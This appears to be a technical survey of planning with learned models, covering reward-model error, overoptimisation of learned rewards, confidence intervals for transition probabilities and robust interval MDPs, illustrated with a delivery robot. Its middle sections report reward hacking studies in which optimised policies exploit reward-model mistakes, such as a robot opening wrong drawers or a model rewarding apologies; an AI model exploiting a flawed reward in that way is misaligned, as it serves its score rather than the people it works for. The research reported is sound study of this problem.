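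The bound held in all 525 artificial control problems where the researchers compared it with the actual value error, but in the median case it was about 65 times too large. They also measured how fast the two models improve with data, using between 2,000 and 200,000 samples from an environment made of random neural networks. With ten times as many samples, the reward model's squared error fell by a factor of about 9, and the transition model's by a factor of only about 1.3. One likely reason is that the reward model predicts one number and the transition model predicts twelve. The reward labels were also exact, unlike ratings from people.

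These rates determine how to divide a budget. The transition error falls with data at exponent α (0.11 in the experiment), and the reward error at exponent β (0.96). At the split that minimises the bound, spending on each model is proportional to its exponent times its remaining share of the bound. The number of reward labels should therefore grow as the number of transitions to the power (1 + α)/(1 + β), or about 0.57, so a designer who collects 100 times as many transitions needs only about 14 times as many reward labels. The direction of this ratio is much more reliable than its exact value. On 30 control problems, the formula with its worst-case constants gave about 2,000 times too many transitions per reward label. With measured sensitivities in place of those constants, its error fell to about 5 per cent in the median nonlinear case, but obtaining those measurements may be impractical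 for a large system. A designer whose planner has exact, deterministic rules can skip the calculation and spend the whole budget on the reward model.

*On Training in Imagination* also compares buying careful ratings with buying many cheap ones. Careful ratings are better if doubling the price of a rating more than halves its noise variance, and cheap ones are better if it less than halves the variance. This applies only to noise, since buying more cheap ratings does not remove any bias they have.

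### Predicting the outcome without simulating it

If each simulated step adds error, a planner might do better to predict the final score directly. Lee and colleagues study this for software agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. A run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to reason through how two programs would train and predict which one would do better.

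For a simulator with an error of ε in each of H stages and an evaluator with an error of ε_eval, Lee and colleagues bound the loss from a wrong choice by 2(min(1, Hε) + ε_eval). For a direct predictor with error ε_w, the bound is 2ε_w. With 20 stages, ε = 0.01 and ε_eval = 0.05, the direct predictor has the better guarantee if its error is below 0.25. They also prove that a simulation computed from the same inputs adds no evidence about the real outcome, so the best possible direct predictor is at least as good as any simulator. The proof compares ideal decision rules and ignores the computation they require. This matters in chess, where the rules and the position determine the result of perfect play, but no network can reliably predict that result without search. When the rules are exact and deterministic, ε is 0 and only the evaluator's error remains.

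Lee and colleagues' own predictor, ForeCritic, is a language model with 9 billion parameters. It reads the task, a report on the data and two programs, and outputs the probability that each program would score higher. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs it picked the winner 79.4 per cent of the time, up from 54.5 per cent before training. On 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it was right 71.5 per cent of the time. Two large language models that reasoned about the runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, had scored 61.5 and 58.8 per cent on the full collection of pairs.

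In the AIDE agent, ForeCritic replaced the trial runs during the search. The average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds, and the average score barely changed, from 0.600 to 0.599. Another predictor, which was right on only 56 per cent of pairs, saved about as much time but lowered the average score to 0.499. These averages come from one run of each of ten tasks.

The results support training on real outcomes more strongly than they support skipping the simulation. The language models that simulated the runs were not trained on the 5,000 executed pairs, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare training signals at equal scale. ForeCritic also predicts which program will win, and that can differ from the program with the higher average score. In Lee and colleagues' example, one program always scores 0.6, and the other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise.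 The second program wins more often, but its average score is 0.31.

### Optimising against a learned reward

No rule defines the quality of a language model's answer, so developers have to estimate the whole reward. They train a reward model on comparisons, in which somebody marks the better of two answers, and then adjust the language model to score highly. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality first rises during this optimisation and then stalls or falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

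Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how this depends on the number of comparisons. They replaced the human judges with a 70-billion-parameter reward model so that they would know the true quality of every answer, and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used the small model to pick the best of N, and checked the choice against the large model. The result has not yet been tested with real human judgements.

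In their theory, the true gain is at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far optimisation has shifted the choice of answers from the original model's. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a K of about 8. The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the experiments, the best true gain at each M closely followed the predicted √log M, although plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest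 reward model.

The independent score can start to fall early in training. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written marking criteria, the independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. Very simple mistakes can cause such a gap. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

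Optimisation can also improve true performance while making a particular failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Jiaxuan Luo, Xingguo Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a learned model's scores of camera images as the reward. Successes rose from 17 to 27 per cent of attempts, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose from 14 to 25 per cent. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, successes rose to 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures only to 16 per cent. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot.

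If training maximises reward with a penalty for departing from the initial policy, the ideal policy multiplies each run's initial probability by e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average of all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall, so both became more frequent, while attempts that achieved little became less frequent. Before training, the reward model ranked a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. Comparing average rewards from before training correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow in all nine of the *CriticHack* studies, though the researchers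 made two of the predictions after training.

They also found a repair that combines the simulator's exact data on which objects moved with a rule they added about which movements could count. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and gave those to the same reward model. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Training with these scores raised successes to 31 per cent and wrong-drawer failures only to 16 per cent, much like training with the simulator's own record.

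### Planning with several possible rewards

If the designers can't settle on one reward function, they can give the planner a set of them. Worst-case planning scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward function in the set. When each reward has its own independent interval, the worst case for every policy is the bottom of every interval, so the planner only has to solve an ordinary MDP with those lower rewards. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same reward function, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall across the set is smallest.

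The two criteria can give different results for the loop. Suppose the designers know a delivery is worth 1 and believe circling is worth between 0 and 0.05 per step, again with γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Value if circling is worth 0 | Value if circling is worth 0.05 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle for 160 steps, then deliver | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

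Worst-case planning delivers at once. Minimax regret circles for 160 steps first, because the set includes a reward function under which the loop is worth five deliveries. If the designers find that value absurd, they should remove such functions from the set. With an upper limit of 0.01 per step, the loop is worth at most 1, and delivering at once has no regret under any remaining reward function. Worst-case planning has the opposite weakness. It gives up a real benefit whenever the set contains a reward function under which that benefit doesn't exist.

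For neural-network reward models, the usual set is an ensemble, several models trained separately on the ratings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to estimate the uncertainty in a reward. A planner can then use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. There is some theoretical support for this caution in a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, cited by Aouad and colleagues. It shows that a policy trained on the single best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

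Collecting new judgements as the policy changes also helps, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining brings a smaller gain. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If the people who rated the robot's trips saw only how smoothly it drove, every model in the ensemble will give the loop about 0.05 per step. These estimates will be so close together that the set of rewards used in worst-case planning will leave out the true reward of 0, and the robot will still drive in circles.

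## Confidence intervals for learned probabilities

Counts of outcomes can support a guarantee that an ensemble's spread does not provide. Designers can use 9 deliveries in 10 trials to compute a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true probability in at least a stated share of cases. If many teams each ran 10 trials of the short route and used a valid 95 per cent method, at least 95 per cent of them would get a range containing the route's true success rate, but no team could tell from its own trials whether its range did.

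### From counts to bounds

Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of flips needed for a stated accuracy, also works in the other direction. After N trials, with a permitted risk of error δ, the interval is the observed share plus or minus

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

For a 95 per cent interval, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The short route's 10 trials give a margin of √(3.69/20), or 0.43, so its success rate lies between 0.47 and 1. The long route's 400 trials give a margin of 0.07 and a range from 0.78 to 0.92.

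The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) is usually narrower. It excludes every success rate that would make a count at least as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. If the short route's true rate were 0.555, the chance of 9 or more deliveries in 10 would be only 2.5 per cent, and if it were 0.997, the chance of 9 or fewer would be the same. The short route's interval therefore runs from about 0.55 to 1, and the long route's runs from 0.81 to 0.88. The short route's interval still contains the long route's, so the trials don't show which route is better, but the long route has a much higher lower bound.

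Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of trials. It holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that a yes-or-no result varies less when one answer is rare. This makes the interval much wider than necessary for small risks. Suppose the designers' estimate of 0.99 for each walkway tile came from 300 crossings of a tile, with 3 falls. Hoeffding's interval includes fall risks of up to 0.088 per tile, and at that rate the robot would cross all 50 tiles about 1 per cent of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval goes up to only 0.029, which gives 23 per cent. The true figure is 36 per cent, so both lower bounds are correct, but Hoeffding's is too low to be much use.

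Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared methods for computing these intervals in *What Are the Odds?*. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for probabilities near 0 or 1, and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval for those near ½. In the worst case, both need fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality for the same precision. They also warn that several popular intervals reach their stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities, or fail when samples are few. The textbook interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails with few samples. For example, if a tile's true survival rate is 0.99, ten crossings will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The estimated standard error is then 0, and the "95 per cent interval" shrinks to the single value 1, which excludes the true rate.

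### Covering the whole model at once

A planner uses many probabilities together, and one wrong confidence interval may be enough to produce a bad plan. In a model with 1,000 unknown transition probabilities, 95 per cent intervals could miss the true value for 50 of them on average. Designers usually address this with the union bound, by which the chance that at least one interval fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, they allow each of the 1,000 intervals a risk of 0.005 per cent.

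Splitting the risk δ among the intervals widens each one only modestly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The term ln(2/δ) rises from 3.7 to 10.6, which makes each Hoeffding interval 1.7 times as wide. Keeping the original width would take 2.9 times as many trials. For the robot's two routes, each interval gets a risk of 2.5 per cent, and the short route's Clopper–Pearson lower bound falls only from 0.555 to 0.51.

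The intervals turn the model into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. If every interval contains the true probability, the true MDP is among those that fit the bounds, so a policy's lowest value over all of them is a lower bound on its value in the world. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes this construction and, for an untried action, assigns every next state the interval from 0 to 1.

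Knowing the support, meaning which transitions are possible, can raise these lower bounds. If the door that rarely opens did so once in 1,000 tries, Hoeffding's interval for its chance of opening would run from 0 to 0.044. Because that interval includes 0, the lower bound on the chance of ever getting through would also be 0. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* therefore lets designers who know a transition is possible replace its lower limit of 0 with a tiny positive number. This raises the lower bound for a robot that can retry forever from 0 to 1.

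The permitted risk has to be divided by the number of transitions, but Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, print a formula that divides the margin instead. With 1,000 samples of each action and 1,000 transitions, that would cut the margin from 0.043 to 0.00004, and nearly all the intervals would miss the true probabilities. The formula is probably a slip, since they describe their guarantee as the standard one, but anyone who copied it would get intervals that narrow as the model grows.

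### What known support saves

When the rules give an action only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1, so it needs no interval and uses none of the permitted risk. An action with two outcomes needs only one interval. If the chance of crossing a tile is 0.99 ± 0.01, the chance of falling is 0.01 ± 0.01, and either both intervals are correct or both are wrong. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that this does not work with three outcomes, because the margin on the third would be the sum of the margins on the other two.

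Some probabilities don't affect the answer. Suppose the robot can drive back and forth between two tiles but sometimes slips and stays where it is. If it only has to deliver the parcel eventually, the slip rate makes no difference, because the robot can always get from one tile to the other. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that this holds for every action inside an end component, so designers need only the graph of possible transitions for those actions, not data. The slip rate would matter if the task had a deadline or a discount.

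Knowing that an action has few possible outcomes gives the largest reduction in the number of samples needed. Weissman's bound limits the error of a whole distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and true probabilities (twice the total variation distance).

1. The summed difference is twice the largest amount by which the observed share of any event exceeds its true probability, where an event is any set of outcomes.
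2. With k possible outcomes there are 2^k sets. The empty set and the full set can't be wrong, which leaves 2^k − 2.
3. For any one event, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of t or more to e^(−2Nt²).
4. By the union bound, the chance that some event has such an excess is at most (2^k − 2)·e^(−2Nt²).
5. Setting this equal to δ, solving for t and doubling gives √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / N).

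Each extra outcome doubles the number of events, so the logarithm grows in proportion to k, the number of possible outcomes. With 1,000 samples at 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 1.18 if the next state could be any of 1,000 and 0.10 if the rules allow only three. The largest possible difference is 2, so a bound of 1.18 is not very informative. To reach 0.10 with 1,000 possible outcomes, the designers would need about 145,000 samples of that one action.

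Part of this gap reflects the choice of bound. Suppose all 1,000 samples fell on the same three outcomes, but the designers did not know that the other 997 were impossible. Separate Hoeffding intervals, with the 5 per cent risk divided by 1,000, would put each of the three probabilities within 0.073 of its observed share. The unseen outcomes could then have a total probability of at most 0.22, which limits the summed difference to 0.44. Knowing that only three outcomes are possible would still reduce that limit by a factor of more than four. If all 1,000 outcomes were possible and equally likely, however, no choice of bound would help much, because about 37 per cent of them would not appear in the sample.

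Dividing the permitted risk over fewer transitions saves much less. For a site with 1,000 states and four actions in each, designers who don't know the support have to divide the 5 per cent risk among 4 million combinations of state, action and next state, and 1,000 samples of each action give a margin of 0.097. If the map leaves three possible next states per action, they divide the risk among 12,000 combinations, and the margin is 0.081. This is 17 per cent narrower, and the original margin could be reached with 31 per cent fewer samples.

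### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Designers seldom fix the number of trials beforehand. They run some, compute the intervals, and run more if the intervals are too wide. This invalidates the guarantee of ordinary intervals, which holds only for one sample size chosen in advance. Each new interval is another that could miss the true probability. For a standard interval based on the normal distribution, computing it at ten evenly spaced sample sizes instead of one raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong from 5 to about 19 per cent.

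Stopping the trials once the interval is narrow enough also makes a misleading sample more likely. A Clopper–Pearson interval is narrowest when the observed share is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky run of deliveries can end the trials before later failures correct the estimate. A single Hoeffding interval avoids this problem because its width depends only on the number of trials, so the designers know from the start when they will stop. The problem returns when a planner combines several intervals into a range for the value.

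Kueffner and colleagues give an extreme example, adapted here to the robot. The route leads through a gate that always opens and then over a walkway the robot crosses with probability p. The planner has hardly tried the gate, so the gate's interval is still 0 to 1, and the range for the chance of completing the route runs from 0 to the walkway's upper bound. Suppose the planner stops when this range is narrower than some width, and that width happens to equal p. It then stops only when the upper bound is below p, so the range it reports always excludes the true chance of completing the route, which is p. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average strays over an endless run of trials, implies that the planner will eventually stop.

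For this reason, Kueffner and colleagues reject proofs in six earlier works, including the 2022 paper by Suilen and colleagues, but they have not shown that the published results are wrong. They found no case in which the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality consistently fail, because the inequality is conservative enough to offset much of the flaw's effect. The evidence of a problem is stronger for Clopper–Pearson intervals, since an earlier analysis calculated that repeated use falls short of the stated confidence for some settings.

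One fix is to divide the permitted risk among the checks as well. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its union bound over next states, state-action pairs and updates of the model. How the risk is divided matters more here than the number of transitions did. Suppose the designers check every 100 trials and allow the first check half of the 5 per cent, the second a quarter, and so on. Each halving adds the same amount to ln(2/δ), so in the long run this term grows in proportion to the number of trials and cancels the benefit of the extra data. The margin never falls below 0.059, however many trials they run. If the shares are instead proportional to 1/i², where i is the number of the check, the term grows much more slowly, and the margin after 10,000 trials is 0.026, compared with 0.014 for a single check planned in advance. Halving the risk at each check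 works if the total number of trials doubles from one check to the next, but the designers may then have to wait a long time between checks.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with at least the stated confidence. Designers can therefore check the interval after every trial and stop at any time without losing that guarantee. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and Kueffner and colleagues apply it to MDPs.

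One of their constructions is easiest to understand as a bet. To test whether the short route's success rate could be q, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each trial, the gambler estimates the chance of success from the trials so far, for example as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After the trial, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the chance the gambler gave to the actual outcome, divided by the chance of that outcome under q. If q is the true rate, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many trials are run. The designers can therefore discard any q against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining values form the 95 per cent interval. After 9 successful deliveries in 10 trials, the wealth against q = 0.45 is 21.8, so 0.45 is discarded.

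For the robot's routes, this gives:

| Method, at 95% | Short route, 9 of 10 | Long route, 340 of 400 | Valid if designers stop when they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.47 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.92 | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.55 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.88 | No |
| Confidence sequence | 0.45 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.91 | Yes |

The freedom to stop costs some width compared with Clopper–Pearson, but hardly any compared with Hoeffding.

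Kueffner and colleagues also devised a "value test" that bounds the average value of the next states without bounding each outcome's probability separately. A Bellman backup uses only this average. The test places one bet on the whole distribution of outcomes and finds the lowest and highest averages consistent with the result, so the permitted error probability does not have to be divided among an action's outcomes. In tests on single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used the entire permitted error probability on a single look at the data.

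They then compared 20 methods on standard verification models with known support, in 320 combinations of model and method, and averaged ten runs of each. A program had to find the best chance of reaching a goal to a set precision. The score is the number of samples a method needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model, averaged over the models with a geometric mean. These are some of the results:

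| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Betting test for each probability | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, risk divided over looks, values updated during sampling | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson in separate rounds, slowly growing | 5.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson in separate rounds, doubling | 19 |
| Hoeffding in separate rounds, doubling | 22 |
| 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues, corrected | 50 |

Kueffner and colleagues summarise this as 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. That figure compares the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. Against the value test alone, the ratio is 50 to 1.3, or about 38. They reimplemented the 2019 method because its original code did not divide the risk properly, and they gave it several later improvements, so the comparison is not biased against it in that respect.

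Better intervals account for only a small part of the gain. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson in doubling rounds lowers the score from 22 to 19. Updating the values more often makes a much larger difference, because the program can direct sampling towards promising actions sooner. The older methods collect a whole batch, compute every interval and solve the model before they sample again, while the new ones can use each sample as it arrives. The models were of moderate size and each run was limited to 120 seconds. The value test ran out of time on one model.

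### Known motion and unknown noise

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) covers systems whose equations of motion are known exactly, so that only the disturbances must be learned from data. In its drone example, the next velocity is the present velocity plus the control input, and the next position follows from the same quantities. Gusts then add a random amount to both. The distribution of the gusts is unknown, so the method uses recorded gusts to build an interval MDP.

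1. Divide the possible positions and velocities into regions, each of which becomes a state.
2. Use the equations to find out which regions the drone can aim for. Aiming for a region is an available action only if, from every point of the present region, some control input would take the drone exactly to the target's centre in still air.
3. Add each recorded gust to that centre and count how many of the results fall in each region.
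4. Turn these counts into intervals, with the permitted risk divided over all of them.
5. Find the policy with the best guaranteed chance of success, and translate its actions back into control inputs.

The second step produces the legal structure without statistical error. The third needs few samples because it reuses the same gusts for every action. Estimating 1,000 actions separately with 20,000 samples each would take 20 million flights, but here 20,000 gusts are enough for all of them. The intervals are not independent, but the union bound doesn't require that. Because the drone aims for a fixed centre, the outcome does not depend on where in the region it started, so the division into regions adds no error that grows with the horizon.

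The second step can rule out too much. If the controls are too weak to reach a target's centre from even one corner of a region, the model drops the action, even though the drone could take it from most points. In *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis*, Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues (2024) instead let an action aim for either of two neighbouring centres, and widen its intervals to cover both cases. They tested this in simulation on an object that had to bring its position and velocity close to zero within five steps without leaving a permitted range. They drew 20,000 noise samples and allowed each interval a one in 100 million risk of missing the true probability.

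On grids of 11 by 11 and 15 by 15 regions, the original method left no usable actions, while the new one gave 62 per cent of the states a positive chance of reaching the goal. On a 20 by 20 grid, the figures were 62.5 per cent for the original and 68.5 per cent for the new method, which needed four times as many transitions. These percentages count states with any chance of success, however small, so they measure how much of the model was usable rather than how good the guarantees were. The new method's total risk of error rose from 0.0006 on the coarsest grid to 0.05 on a 22 by 22 grid, because a finer grid has more intervals that can fail.

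Coppola and colleagues computed their intervals with the scenario approach, a method from optimisation under uncertainty. The equations are those of Clopper–Pearson, except that they divide the permitted risk by the number of samples a second time. With their settings, this extra division makes an interval around ½ about a quarter wider than necessary. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, switched to Clopper–Pearson. In a simulated car-parking task with 10,000 noise samples and a total risk of 5 per cent, this gave tighter intervals and higher guaranteed probabilities of success. Their method also works without exact equations of motion if it has samples of the noise-free motion and a limit on how sharply that motion can change.

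*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) compares two models of a simulated drone with the same states and actions. One uses probability intervals, and the other treats the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. The drone reached its goal much less often than forecast when planning used exact probabilities, while the forecast with intervals was consistently a safe lower bound on the actual success rate.

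Kueffner and colleagues question the proofs of six methods. The method of Badings and colleagues is also one of them, because it collects more gust samples and starts again whenever the guarantee is too weak. Using a fixed number of samples, like the 20,000 in Coppola and colleagues' test, avoids that objection.

### What every interval assumes

All these methods assume that the samples are independent. In an MDP this follows from the Markov assumption, which fails if the state leaves out something that affects the outcomes. Suppose the 400 trials of the long route took place over 20 days, and the weather, which the model omits, made each day's deliveries either all succeed or all fail. The designers would have only 20 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin would be 0.30 instead of 0.07.

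The environment also has to stay the same. If the long route delivered 190 of 200 parcels in summer and 150 of 200 in winter, the total is again 340 of 400, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is again 0.81 to 0.88. It contains neither the summer rate of 0.95 nor the winter rate of 0.75. Suilen and colleagues offer intervals for environments that change. These start from a prior range, weighted by a number of imaginary trials, and can widen again when new data conflict with the old. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them with Hoeffding's intervals and with single estimates. It notes that all three approach the true probabilities as data accumulate in a fixed environment, but only Hoeffding's intervals carry a statistical guarantee for a finite sample.

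Finally, the support has to be right. If the map omits a transition, that transition's interval is 0 to 0, and more data will not widen it. Methods that start without a map therefore have to learn the support first, using an assumed p_min. Wrong equations of motion cause a similar problem. If a drone's equations leave out a parcel it is carrying, the drone will miss the centres it aims for even in still air, and more gust samples will only narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

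## Planning for the worst probabilities the data allow

A cautious planner can compare the lower ends of the two routes' confidence intervals. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, these are 0.55 for the short route and 0.81 for the long one, so the planner now takes the long route. If the true rates are 0.70 and 0.85, its forecast is a little too low instead of far too high.

Longer plans need the same caution at every step. A robust MDP has a set of possible transition functions instead of a single one, and the planner usually prepares for the worst member of the set. In an interval MDP, the set contains every transition function that fits the intervals. The robust Bellman backup is

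V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed after action a in state s. The minimum over this set is the only change from the ordinary backup. It turns planning into a game in which the planner picks an action and an imagined opponent then picks the allowed distribution with the lowest average value. The opponent is only a device for calculating a lower bound.

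### Solving for the worst distribution

Suppose an action can take the robot to the customer (worth 1) with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, take it to a crossing from which half of all parcels arrive (worth 0.5) with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3, or make it fall (worth 0) with a probability between 0.02 and 0.2.

The three lower limits add up to only 0.57, so the opponent must distribute the remaining 0.43 among the outcomes. It does the most damage by giving as much as possible to the worst outcome first.

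1. The fall rises from 0.02 to its limit of 0.2, which uses 0.18 and leaves 0.25.
2. The crossing rises from 0.05 to its limit of 0.3, which uses the remaining 0.25.
3. Reaching the customer stays at 0.5.

The worst-case value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. No other allowed distribution gives a lower value, since any change would have to move probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

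Giving the spare probability to the best outcome first produces the highest possible value. The probability of reaching the customer rises to 0.9, the remaining 0.03 raises the probability of the crossing to 0.08, and the probability of the fall stays at 0.02, so the value is 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94. The survey by Suilen and colleagues gives this procedure for both cases. The planner has to sort the outcomes again whenever their values change, but sorting takes little computation, so a robust sweep takes little longer than an ordinary one.

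Weissman's bound gives a different kind of set because it limits the total error across the distribution instead of the error in each probability. Suppose the observed shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their summed difference from the true probabilities is at most 0.2. The opponent can then move half of that, 0.1, from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.7. Without a map, the opponent could put that 0.1 on the worst state anywhere on the site, even one the action can never lead to.

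### Pessimism for acting, optimism for exploring

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy's true value lies between its worst-case and best-case values. The best achievable value therefore lies between the results of the pessimistic and optimistic calculations. The pessimistic plan's true value is at least as high as its forecast, but the optimistic plan's true value may be far below its forecast.

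Optimism is still useful for deciding what to try next. A pessimistic planner takes the long route every time, so it collects no more data about the short one and would keep avoiding it even if the short route's true success rate were 0.95. An optimistic planner compares the upper limits, which are almost 1 for the short route and 0.88 for the long one, and tries the short route. If the short route is not as good as its upper limit suggests, failures bring that limit down. After 21 deliveries in 30 trials, for example, the limit would be about 0.85, and the planner would switch to the long route. If the true rates are 0.70 and 0.85, the 20 extra trials lose about three more parcels than the long route would have.

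The 2022 learning method of Suilen and colleagues therefore explores with the optimistic policy and, whenever someone stops it, returns the pessimistic one. This assumes that failures during exploration are acceptable. If a robot could injure someone, its designers may have to collect the data in a simulator or limit which actions the robot can try.

### How freely the opponent may choose

The backup takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is correct only if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. Intervals have this property, since choosing a high slip rate for one tile leaves the full interval available for the next.

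Some sets link only the actions within one state, and the best policy may then have to be random. In an example adapted from the survey by Suilen and colleagues, the robot reaches a junction where a cleaning crew blocks the left corridor with probability x and the right corridor otherwise, with x between 0.1 and 0.9. A clear corridor is worth 100 and a blocked one 50. If the opponent sees which corridor the robot has chosen before it sets x, it can make that corridor blocked with probability 0.9, so either choice is worth 55. If it has to set x without seeing the choice, the robot can toss a coin and expect 75 whatever x is. Always going left would still be worth only 55, because the opponent knows the policy.

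When the set links different states, the best policy may also need memory. If all the tiles share an unknown slip rate, slips on the first ten are evidence about the eleventh, so the robot should take them into account. Computation also becomes harder. The survey summarises 2013 results by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem for discounted rewards and convex sets. A set is convex if averaging the probabilities of any two allowed models gives another allowed model.

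| What the set of models may link | Form of policy that is always sufficient | Computing a policy's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rectangular) | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
| Actions in the same state | Random choice in each state | Polynomial time |
| Anything | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Intervals are convex, but a list of five candidate maps is not, and without convexity the calculation is NP-hard in all three rows.

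In the static version of the game, the opponent must keep the same choice each time the robot returns to a place, while in the dynamic version it can choose again at every visit. For rectangular sets and policies without memory, both versions give the same value. The opponent faces the same state and the same future values at each visit, so the same distribution is worst every time.

The difference returns when the policy has memory. Planners usually add memory to the state, so "at the door, first try" and "at the door, second try" become two states. In a rectangular calculation, the opponent can then choose a different probability for each, even if the door's true probability never changes. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, warn that this makes the bounds overly conservative.

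### Keeping the map's transitions

If a transition's interval includes 0, the opponent can delete the transition by setting its probability to 0. If the transition is the rare door opening, the robot's position at the door forms an end component in some allowed models but not in others, so the planner cannot find the end components once and reuse them. Interval MDPs therefore usually give every possible transition a lower limit above zero. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* notes that ordinary reachability calculations still work when an interval includes 0, but that more general temporal-logic requirements become much harder to handle.

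The interval for an impossible transition has to be exactly 0 to 0. If railings rule out a fall but the designers use an interval of 0 to 0.01, the worst-case calculation uses 0.01, and it predicts that a robot patrolling the walkway forever will fall with probability 1.

The tiny lower limit for a known transition must not exceed its true probability, or the set will exclude the true model. Such a small limit also helps little when a robot has a deadline, since a limit of one in a million guarantees only about a 0.001 chance of getting through the door in 1,000 tries.

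### Fifty tiles at their worst

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it assumes the worst probabilities for the robot everywhere at once. This combination may be implausible even if each probability is plausible on its own. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker raise this objection against policies from interval MDPs.

Suppose the designers record 300 crossings of each tile in the 50-tile walkway, 15,000 in total, and see 6 falls on each, which matches the true fall rate of 0.02. If they treat the tiles as unrelated, they need 50 intervals and have to divide the 5 per cent risk of error among them. The upper limit on each tile's fall rate is then about 0.062. If every tile had that fall rate, the robot would cross the whole walkway only 4 per cent of the time, although its true chance is 36 per cent.

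The objection is right in this case. At a fall rate of 0.062 on every tile, 15,000 crossings would produce about 930 falls, and the designers saw 300. Each interval allows for an unlucky sample on its own tile, but planning against the opponent means assuming that all 50 samples understated the fall rate by nearly the largest possible amount.

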